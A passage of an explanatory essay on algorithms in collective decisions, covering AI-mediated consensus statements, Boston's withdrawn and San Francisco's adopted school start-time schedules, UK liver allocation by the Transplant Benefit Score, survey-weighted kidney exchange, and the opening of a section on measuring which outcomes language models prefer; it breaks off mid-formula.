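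Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a remaining disagreement. This is a good answer if the statement is meant to inform a later decision, but it is less helpful if the statement is supposed to be the decision, because a town cannot lower the voting age only for those who agree. They also admit that the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

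Maximising endorsement has another drawback as groups grow. A follow-up essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that with large groups it might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". For example, almost everyone could endorse a statement that young people's views deserve respect, but it would leave the voting age unchanged. The essay suggests starting with small groups. 1,000 people could form 100 groups of ten, and the system could look for common ground among the groups' statements, then among clusters of groups. People could inspect each stage, but nobody has yet shown that this approach prevents bland statements.

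The essay also says that designers can adjust how rankings are combined, for instance to give minorities more influence. An earlier version of the system was tested with formulas ranging from one that counted everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Prediction is another source of unfairness, because language models may be worse at guessing the preferences of people who write non-standard English. When the model gets a person's ranking wrong, the system counts a vote that doesn't reflect that person's preferences. Participants can partly correct this when they rank and criticise the statements themselves.

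*Habermolt* (2026) proposes handing more of that work to AI representatives, which would deliberate on people's behalf. Without them, people must read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can deliberate. Representatives would save a great deal of time, but one that misunderstood its owner could keep misrepresenting her until she checked what it had agreed to.

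### Building in a veto

Recent work has tried to build protection for minorities into the objective. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness standard to each token, a word or part of a word, as a language model writes. One version maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied participant. Another maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction. For two people, satisfaction scores of 9 and 1 give a product of 9, while scores of 4 and 4 give 16, so the second outcome ranks higher despite its lower total.

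*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses the proportional veto core, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin first studied in the early 1980s. Under this standard, a group of 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. Larger groups can block more options. In the investment game, the rich player is a quarter of the electorate, so she could block any rule in roughly the worst quarter for her, which would normally include one that pays her nothing.

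*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the different question of which options a society should consent to at all, including limits on what autonomous systems may do. In this version, a minority's power to block also depends on how many people approve of the options it challenges. This gives a gradual transition between protecting minorities in proportion to their size and following the majority.

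This kind of veto would have protected the rich player even if contributions were compulsory. But its strength depends on the list of alternatives. If someone added enough slightly different rules that all paid her nothing, those rules would make up more than a quarter of the list, and she could no longer block them all.

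## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Parents arrange jobs and childcare around school timetables, so new timetables are harder to try out than the two sharing rules in DeepMind's investment game, which players tested for ten rounds each before voting. In December 2017, Boston's public school district announced new computer-optimised start times, then withdrew them about two weeks later because so many parents objected. San Francisco changed its schools' start times in 2021 with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's, and the new times lasted.

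### Fifty fewer buses

One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses a district needs. Boston spent more per pupil on transport than any other American district, and in April 2017 it invited researchers to compete to design better routes. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

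The algorithm in *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) prepares several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then chooses one set per school so that buses can go on to other schools as often as possible. A school may use more buses than it needs if those buses finish early enough to serve another school. In tests on invented districts, giving the algorithm two sets per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%.

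The algorithm needed 530 buses, while the district's planners had used 650. The district cautiously removed 50 in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The algorithm took 30 minutes to do what took human experts 3,000 hours, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. This speed let the district estimate what different start times would cost. In 2016, changing one school's start time had unexpectedly cost more than $1 million.

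### Four aims and a weighted sum

Boston's start times mostly dated from 1990, when the district divided its schools into three groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. It was supposed to rotate the groups every five years but never did. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8 a.m. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, because puberty shifts the body clock and makes it hard for them to fall asleep early.

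In autumn 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, in 15-minute steps, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, then averaged them for each school, giving parents twice as much weight as staff. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular. Raising the average score by one percentage point could take dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district decided that the average was not very meaningful, because every time had supporters and critics at every school, and turned to broader aims on which people agreed more.

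The rescaling removed differences between people who rate everything high and people who rate everything low, but it also hid how strongly each person felt. If 7:15 is the least favourite time of two parents, it scores 0 for both, even if one would lose her job and the other would only be tired.

The district's consultation produced four aims: to start as many high-school students as possible after 8 a.m., to finish as few elementary pupils as possible after 4 p.m., to give priority to schools with many pupils who have special educational needs, and to spend the savings on buses in classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all four equitably. The algorithm minimises a weighted sum,

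w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

where each c measures how badly a schedule does on one aim and each w is the weight that policymakers give it. Some costs depend on one school at a time, such as a penalty for a high school that starts too early. The bus cost depends on pairs of schools, and is lower when a bus that finishes at one can start soon for the other.

There are too many possible schedules to check them all, so the program starts with a random schedule, finds the best times for a few schools while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. It then tries again from other random schedules. In tests this came close to the best possible score, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

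The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal". Other scenarios would have been optimal with different weights, so the label mainly reflects the district's preferred trade-off. The plan would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. It would also have made up to $18 million available for classrooms.

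### Two weeks in December

On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously for the reform. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, it approved a policy that all future schedules should optimise the agreed criteria, though some news reports said it had adopted the schedule. The district did not announce the start times until the next day, so support for the criteria did not show that people supported the schedule that best met them.

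Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that the schedule would have changed the times of 105 of the 125 schools. Some young children would have started at 7:15 a.m. and gone home as early as 1:15 p.m. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes schools moving from 9:30 to 7:15, families managing as many as three bus schedules, and a petition with over 8,000 signatures. Some parents also complained that their teenagers would finish too late for jobs and activities.

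Many of the objections were about money. At a public meeting, one mother told Superintendent Tommy Chang that her five children were already missing after-school programmes because she couldn't afford them, and asked, "So, who's going to pay for it?" (GBH, *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students*, 2017). Another parent, Seth Davis, said that a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work (WHDH, *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*). Protesters called the plan "an assault on working families".

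Others objected to how the district had made the decision. In a Bay State Banner article that the Boston Teachers Union republished in part, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance condemned a "soul-less algorithm". They said that the people affected had no say in what data went into it, and that the discussion should have started from respect for Boston's students and families. They agreed that most parents at the district's meetings had supported later starts for high schools, but said that nobody had asked those parents whether they would accept earlier starts for elementary schools.

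The survey asked parents to rate each start time separately, including early ones. A parent's rating of 7:15 doesn't show whether she would accept that time for her six-year-old so that other people's teenagers could sleep longer. With Frisch's method of paired packages, the survey would have asked her about that trade-off directly.

WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times Parents Push Back* (2017) quotes a father, Roy Karp, who called the plan a "fait accompli" followed by "damage control". On its website, the district suggested ways to cope, including letters to employers and transfers to another school, but did not offer to recalculate any single school's start time. On 22 December, Chang shelved the schedule, saying it had disrupted families more than the district intended.

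### What the objective left out

None of the four official aims concerned how far a school's start time would move. A plan that moved a school from 9:30 to 7:15 got the same score as if the school had always started at 7:15. The researchers knew that such changes could matter and that the formula could include them, because their appendix lists limiting change from current times among the terms they explored with the district.

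Adding a term for change means deciding how to measure it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses a small model of San Francisco with ten schools, and one of its two objectives is to keep the average change in start times low. By that measure, moving one school by two hours is as bad as moving eight schools by 15 minutes, since both average 12 minutes across the ten. Most parents would surely disagree. If the term squared each school's change before averaging, the two-hour move would count eight times as much as the eight small ones together.

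Boston's aims also included a penalty for late elementary finishes but none for early elementary starts. A 1:15 p.m. finish therefore met the 4 p.m. aim as well as a 3:55 finish did, and the choice between them could depend on bus costs. Officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down if high schools were to start later, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). Bertsimas and colleagues write that Boston could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes "at little to no cost", but they count only transport costs. Parents would have paid for childcare during the longer afternoons. If 10,000 families had each needed $10 of extra childcare on 180 school days, they would have spent $18 million in a year, as much as the plan was supposed to free for classrooms.

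Families would also have faced the disruption of the change immediately, while the benefits would have continued for as long as the new schedule lasted. Suppose the disruption sets a family back 10 units in the first year, and the new schedule benefits it by 2 units every year. A family whose child stays for three years loses 4 units overall, but over 20 years the school community gains 30 (counting the initial disruption once). An objective that compares only the old schedule with the new one, once everyone has settled in, leaves out the 10 units. Blinder criticises his fellow economists for the same omission.

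### The equity case for changing

The old schedule also harmed people, many of them poor. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods started later on average, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Economically disadvantaged high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* reports that 10% of white students started before 8 a.m., compared with 30% of black students. These figures probably refer to elementary pupils, because most high-school students of any background started before 8. Chang argued at the meeting that the old schedule had privileged white children in elementary school.

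Poorer families also answered the survey less often. Because some schools had few replies, the researchers added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of all parents in the survey. At a school where only three real parents replied, half of the parents' score therefore came from this average. Petitions and public meetings may well have the same bias towards parents with time to spare, so strong protests don't prove that most families were worse off.

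Even so, the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups said the plan would disproportionately harm families of colour, as Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports. This could be true even if the plan spread early starts more evenly, because a parent with an hourly job may lose far more from a 1:15 dismissal than a parent who can work from home. The appendix proposes measuring inequity as the squared difference between two groups' average costs. Costs of 2 and 4 give an inequity of 4, while costs of 8 and 8 give 0, although everyone is worse off. The costs also have to reflect how a start time affects each kind of family, and the survey had too little data to show whether income affected the start times parents preferred for younger children.

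A penalty for changing start times would have worked against equity in one respect, because it would have protected families who already had good start times. Bertsimas said that those who favoured the status quo had the most to lose, and that it is hard to see the big picture when your own children are affected. He was right that objectors weren't weighing the whole city's interests, but nobody had asked them to, and they knew things about their own families that the district did not.

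### Can the missing concerns be added?

Bertsimas and colleagues reply that the families' "legitimate concerns" can be added to the same formula as further objectives. This is correct for many of the concerns. The district could penalise large changes, 7:15 starts for small children, or schedules that set very different start times for schools with many siblings in common. Theorists have also formally studied revising the objective after complaints as a remedy.

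But each new term needs a weight. Suppose the district compares its plan, which moves 105 schools and saves $18 million, with a hypothetical one that moves 40 schools and saves $5 million. The first moves 65 more schools and saves $13 million more, so it is better if moving a school does less than $200,000 worth of harm. Boston's schools average about 430 pupils, so the threshold is about $460 per pupil. If a quarter of the pupils in the moved schools needed childcare at $1,800 a year, the harm would be close to that threshold. The district could survey families to find out how many do, but it is harder to put a dollar value on a five-year-old getting up at 6 a.m.

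Consent is more difficult. A program could limit how many parents object if it could predict their objections, but this would not involve asking them. Karp complained that the district announced decisions first and reacted afterwards.

Bertsimas and colleagues also write that an algorithm frees leaders from the "political whims of special interest groups" and lets them decide by an objective standard the community has accepted. They have a point, because when a district changes one school at a time, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most, and as the 2016 change showed, a favour to one school can leave everyone else much worse off. Published criteria at least let outsiders check whether a decision follows from them.

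But politics had already shaped the standard. The district chose to count parents twice as much as staff and to set the threshold for teenagers at 8:00, although paediatricians recommend 8:30. Policymakers also set the weights, and the community had agreed at most on the broad aims, not on how many early mornings for small children a later start for teenagers is worth. And it is odd to call the objections whims when over 8,000 people signed a petition about their children's bedtimes, their jobs and their childcare.

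William Eger, a manager at the district, said leaders had concluded that they needed to engage the community more so that parents would understand the trade-offs, according to K-12 Dive. That might have helped, since a parent who sees only her own school's new time can't tell how an exception would affect other schools. But the parents who complained about childcare knew more about that part of the trade-off than the model captured. The Regulatory Review, in its discussion of algorithms in city government, says people may resist a system because they don't understand it or because they prefer other trade-offs.

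Boston's start times were still unchanged in 2019, and Chang acknowledged that shelving the plan left "institutional inequities" in place. The teenagers who would have slept longer had no comparable protest movement. The district kept the policy listing the aims that future schedules should optimise.

### Thousands of acceptable schedules in San Francisco

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own start times. He and Martin worked with Zhen Lian, and the three describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, published in *Management Science*. They argue that earlier attempts failed because of policy problems, even though the optimisation was excellent. Policymakers need time and information to weigh concerns other than transport, and can't do this easily if they have to wait for researchers to produce every new schedule.

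The team therefore stopped looking for the single best schedule. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, they used a simpler estimate of transport costs, which let them compute a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. A four-hour meeting would then allow time for several hundred schedules instead of eight. The team narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand that were good enough, meaning that none would ruin the bus budget, and put them in a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick the constraints they wanted and see the best remaining options.

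This works because many different schedules cost nearly the same, much as Nordhaus's "wealth hill" is flat near the top. Once the cost is acceptable, officials can choose among schedules for other reasons. They also don't have to state all their aims and weights in advance. Someone who sees a two-hour shift and dislikes it can rule it out, as Frisch's politicians were supposed to do with their first optimum, but without waiting for an expert to revise the formula. Delarue, Lian and Martin say the experts in San Francisco had many competing aims that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized".

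By April 2021 the district had new start times for its 133 schools. Each would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, whereas before the pandemic there had been as many as 18 different start times. The schedule also made many nearby elementary schools finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together, a goal nobody would have guessed from the bus data. The new schedule saved nearly $5.5 million a year. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three start times.

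A year after the change, a survey of elementary-school parents and staff suggested that a majority approved. A student poster from Georgia Tech, *Surprise?* (2023), analyses answers from what appears to be the same survey. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly better than neutral. It was 3.41 among Asian respondents and 2.98 among African Americans. Parents who got their first choice of time averaged 4.09, those who got their second choice 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. Satisfaction also tended to be about 0.03 points lower for each minute later that a school's start had moved. People seem to have judged the schedule largely by how it affected them, and those who got a bad time were dissatisfied despite the good process.

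Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Correcting for the groups that answered less often barely changed the average, but the correction can't account for differences within a group between parents who replied and parents who didn't.

### Why the comparison is not a controlled test

The interactive tool may not explain San Francisco's success, because much else differed between the two cities. In 2019 California passed a law requiring middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. San Francisco had to comply by autumn 2022, so it could not keep the old times at every school. Boston could always keep its old times, which was what the protesters wanted.

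The pandemic had also upset the routines that a new schedule would normally disrupt. San Francisco's schools sent pupils home in March 2020, and most middle and high schools didn't reopen until August 2021, according to The Nation (2024). Delarue called this a chance to start with a clean slate. Many families had to rearrange their mornings anyway, so changing the schedule was probably much less disruptive than in Boston, whether or not anyone included disruption in the objective being optimized.

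The schedules also differed. San Francisco's earliest start time was 7:50, 35 minutes later than Boston's, and the promised saving was less than a third as large. Boston's parents protested against a plan they had not tried, while San Francisco's parents gave their opinions after a year with theirs. Some of the Boston protesters might have come to accept the plan after trying it, and some San Francisco parents might have signed a petition against theirs before it began.

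The tool solved a problem that Boston had, because it let people who knew the schools reject a schedule before the public saw it. But those people were officials, and a Boston parent who objected to the district deciding for her would still have objected if its staff had made the schedule with a spreadsheet.

*Let's Have a Conversation* tests a way to open the process to more people by putting a language model between the user and the optimiser. A user who doesn't know the mathematics can say what is wrong with a schedule, and the language model changes the objectives or constraints to match. But the model has to interpret the request. If a parent asks for less disruption, it could lower the average change in start times across all schools or limit the largest change at any one school. The start time at her child's school might move by two hours under the first interpretation and by 20 minutes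 under the second.

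## Organ allocation by expected years of life

A health service that receives a donated liver has to choose a patient quickly, and some of the patients it passes over will die waiting. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public authority that allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, has made many of these choices with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The formula estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. The authority offers the liver to the patient with the highest score and, if that patient declines, to the patient with the next highest.

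### How the score works

Before 2018 most livers went to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and the centre chose among its own patients by need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it (*Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, 2025). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that researchers simulated three ways of ranking patients: by need (how soon they would die without a transplant), by utility (how long they would live with one) and by benefit (how much longer they would live with one than without). Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the population the most years of life.

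The score therefore requires two predictions. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built one statistical model for survival on the waiting list and another for survival after a transplant. The current formula uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood tests, and six about the donor. Both predictions stop at five years, so the score is

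(expected years alive out of the next five with this liver) − (expected years alive out of the next five without a transplant).

The developers chose five years because they had the data for that period and not for a longer one, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

The limit can put an older patient ahead of a younger one who has more to gain. The figures for these two patients are invented.

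| Expected years of life | Maya, 30 | George, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Next five years, with this liver | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| **Score** | **1.2** | **2.2** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Whole life, with this liver | 36 | 14.5 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **30** | **12** |

George gets the liver, although Maya would gain 18 more years than he would. Nearly all her extra years come after the limit. Even if the transplant were certain to keep her alive for five years, her score could rise only to 1.6.

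About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, and the first term of the formula is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Because this term hardly varies, the ranking depends mostly on the second term. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the formula mainly measures need, although its developers had presented survival after the transplant as the main reason for using it.

The authority doesn't use the score for everyone. Patients who will die very soon come first, followed by children with a rare liver cancer and people who need several organs. Children also have first claim on part of any liver that surgeons can split. When a liver reaches the remaining adults, a computer randomly selects whether to offer it by score (with 90% probability) or to patients with less common conditions, in order of waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme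 Ninety Month Review* covers the period up to September 2025, in which British surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants and patients accepted 2,389 livers offered by score.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the authority that the five-year limit underestimates what younger patients gain, and that young adults, unlike children, would have to compete directly with everyone else.

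A *Financial Times* investigation of the scheme in November 2023 described Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, who found out by accident that an algorithm was ranking her. Officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned that no doctor could override her score and that she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

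Published research supports the general complaint, though not necessarily Trivedi's absolute version. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) write in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. The authority's own review found that the age mix of recipients had changed by more than chance would explain. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so a change in who needed a liver probably wasn't the cause.

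But Attia, Webb and colleagues also note that death rates became equal across the age range and fewer patients died soon after joining the list. If fairness means that patients of every age have the same risk of dying while they wait, the scheme made allocation fairer. Someone who thinks a death at 30 is worse than a death at 62 will judge the result differently.

The scheme also put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. They made up 20% of the adults who joined the list for a planned transplant in the year before it began. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, criticised the formula for producing results that made no medical sense. If two patients were alike except that one had cancer, the formula predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. That lowered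 that patient's score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years.

This probably happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Those with cancer may have been healthier in other ways. A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This may explain why such patients lived longer on the waiting list, but not why adding cancer to a particular patient's record should raise her predicted survival.

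### The authority's defence and later changes

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by its results. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The results in the ninety-month review are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The figure within two years of joining was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Some of those years include the pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily, so the formula may not have caused the worst figures. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

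Some of the improvement may also have come from making the list national, which helped very ill patients in areas that had received too few livers. The authority introduced the national list and the score together, so a comparison of before and after can't separate their effects.

It has since changed the formula. In October 2022 it re-estimated both models, which corrected the bias against cancer patients but left the five-year limit in place. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It also created a priority group for people whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes acute. Many of them are in their thirties or forties, and 70% used to die within 28 days, according to the Royal Free Hospital. They now come ahead of everyone ranked by score, but only 20 to 25 a year have recently joined the list in this group.

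A formal review of the whole scheme has since made recommendations. In November 2025 the authority's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The score was still in use in 2026.

### Should a health service maximise years of life?

The cancer result was a prediction error. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes using a single model for both groups as one way to avoid it.

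The five-year limit would put George ahead of Maya even if the predictions for both were perfectly accurate, because five-year survival is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the years a patient gains over a lifetime. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting data over longer periods, or adding a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients close to what society thinks is right. They also consider removing age from the formula, but prefer the other two options.

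If the authority had the data and removed the limit, Maya would come before George, and he would probably die. But Maya can expect to live for several years without a transplant, so another liver may reach her in time. If it does, giving this one to George saves both of them. The formula can't account for this because it compares a transplant now with no transplant at all. This is a good argument for urgency, or treating the sickest first. But the authority repeats the choice with every liver, and each time another patient as ill as George may come before Maya, until she is as ill as he was and a transplant may do her less good. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, which discusses allocation in Germany, notes that patients chosen by urgency are often so ill that they survive for less time afterwards.

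Ranking by waiting time is easy to explain and needs no predictions, but it favours patients well enough to wait. The authority still uses it for those at the very top of its list, who are all in immediate danger.

The patient group's strongest argument in 2015 was that younger people "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". This claim about fairness can conflict with maximising years of life even when there is no limit. If a 30-year-old would gain 10 years from a liver and a 60-year-old would gain 12, giving it to the 60-year-old adds more years of life. Somebody who thinks everyone should have a chance to reach 60 would choose the 30-year-old.

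The authority has accepted an argument of this sort for hearts. It used to place children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families protested that children waited five times longer than adults, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports. In December 2026 the authority announced that children would get much higher priority for these hearts.

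Some patients also care about responsibility for the disease. Trivedi called the bias against the young particularly unfair because younger patients were often born with liver disease, while older patients more often developed it through drinking or other habits. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. They think officials drifted towards maximising total benefit partly because it is easier to calculate. The researchers would accept that aim only if a democratic process had chosen it.

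### Kidney weights from the public

A committee that would rather not choose how much weight to give each patient can get the weights from a survey. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public whom they would save and turned the answers into weights for the algorithm. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. If Ann's donor can give to Bob and Bob's donor can give to Ann, they swap. An exchange can involve hundreds of pairs and swaps among three or more, so finding the largest possible number of transplants requires a computer.

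The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Another 289 people then saw every possible pair of eight imaginary patients and chose who in each pair should get the only kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

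To turn 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers gave each type of patient a score p such that the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is

pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

| Patient | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
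| 30, drank heavily, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

By these scores, about 93% of people would choose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over the 70-year-old with the same habits. But about 66% would choose that 70-year-old over a 30-year-old with a history of heavy drinking and cancer. They were probably not just trying to save the most years of life.

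The researchers used the weights only to break ties. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. It never gives up two transplants for one favoured patient, because survey respondents had not been asked whether one young patient should count for more than two old ones.

Even so, the weights had a large effect on who found a match. In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of all patients found a match with or without the weights. Every type of patient had about the same chance without the weights, but with them, the patients people favored most were nearly twice as likely to find a match as those they favored least. The weights reduced the chances of the three types at the bottom of the table, all aged 70.

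Nearly all of this happened among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Other pairs had roughly the same high chance of a match whatever their score. Two 70-year-olds with identical histories could fare very differently because of their blood types, which were not part of the survey.

The researchers got almost the same matches when they replaced the scores with equally spaced ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993). The two sets of scores can lead to different choices. Suppose the program must choose between saving the patients at the top and bottom of the table and saving two healthy 30-year-olds who drank heavily. It would save the first pair under the original scores (1.003 to 0.206) but the second pair under the equally spaced ones (1.996 to 1.993). Such choices apparently had little influence in the simulations. This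 is reassuring, because the scores reflect how often people prefer one patient to another, and a score four times as high doesn't mean that saving that patient is four times as important.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They would want doctors, patients and donors to take part, and they would want anyone judging a patient with skin cancer in remission to know the prognosis. They also point out that leaving race out of the descriptions doesn't rule out subtler bias. Giving each type of patient a single score is only one of many ways to combine people's rankings.

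### Would people give the same answers again?

Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the information appeared. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people almost always gave the same answer again. On choices that divided people, 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual answer. Few of these were accidental. In one of the two studies, participants had to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

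Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

When a survey averages many people's answers, random changes of mind matter less than these figures suggest. If 90% of people really prefer patient A to patient B, but a random 15% of answers are reversed, the survey will find 78% for A. In Freedman's formula, A's score would then be about 3.5 times B's instead of 9 times. A would still rank first, and the simulation results depended almost entirely on the ranking.

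Representing one person with a program is harder. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent. For the least consistent, it also tended to rise over time, which suggests that some of them were changing how they decided. A single language model trained on everyone's answers did worse than the separate models for all groups.

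Simple models usually give each of a patient's characteristics a fixed number of points and add up the points. In the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people decided this way, others let one prominent characteristic settle hard cases, and a few had no clear method or wanted more information. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tests models built around such rules of thumb on the choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected. These models predicted people's choices accurately and gave more insight into how people decided than the alternatives did. But a model fitted to someone's past choices can't show whether she would still stand by them.

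In the larger study, some participants relied more and more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the later ones are better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Asking participants for their reasons would help, but it can also change their answers. Two interviewees, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count.

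## Which outcomes language models rank as better

Freedman and colleagues turned people's choices between imaginary kidney patients into a score for each type of patient. Researchers have since used much the same method to find out which outcomes language models rank as better. Developers don't specify this ranking. They train a model to predict text and then to produce answers that people or other programs rate highly, and neither stage includes a formula for how many jobs are worth a point of inflation. The rankings could still matter, because people ask chatbots about policy and employers have begun to use language models in recruitment.

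### From forced choices to utilities

The best-known attempt to measure how language models rank outcomes is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from two universities and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

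The researchers asked each question ten times with the options in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only roughly 9,000, which a program selected as the most informative.

They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

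Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has a μ of 1, y has a μ of 0 and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. A computer finds the values of μ and σ that best match the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities on choices they had not used to fit them. They report that the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% for a program that answered at random. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Models that did better on a general knowledge test were usually more consistent.

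This is good evidence that the answers follow an order, but it doesn't show whether the order is sensible. A model that always chose the outcome that came first alphabetically would pass both tests perfectly.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The result that drew most attention concerned the value of lives. The researchers varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted a curve,

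U(N) = a ln N + b,

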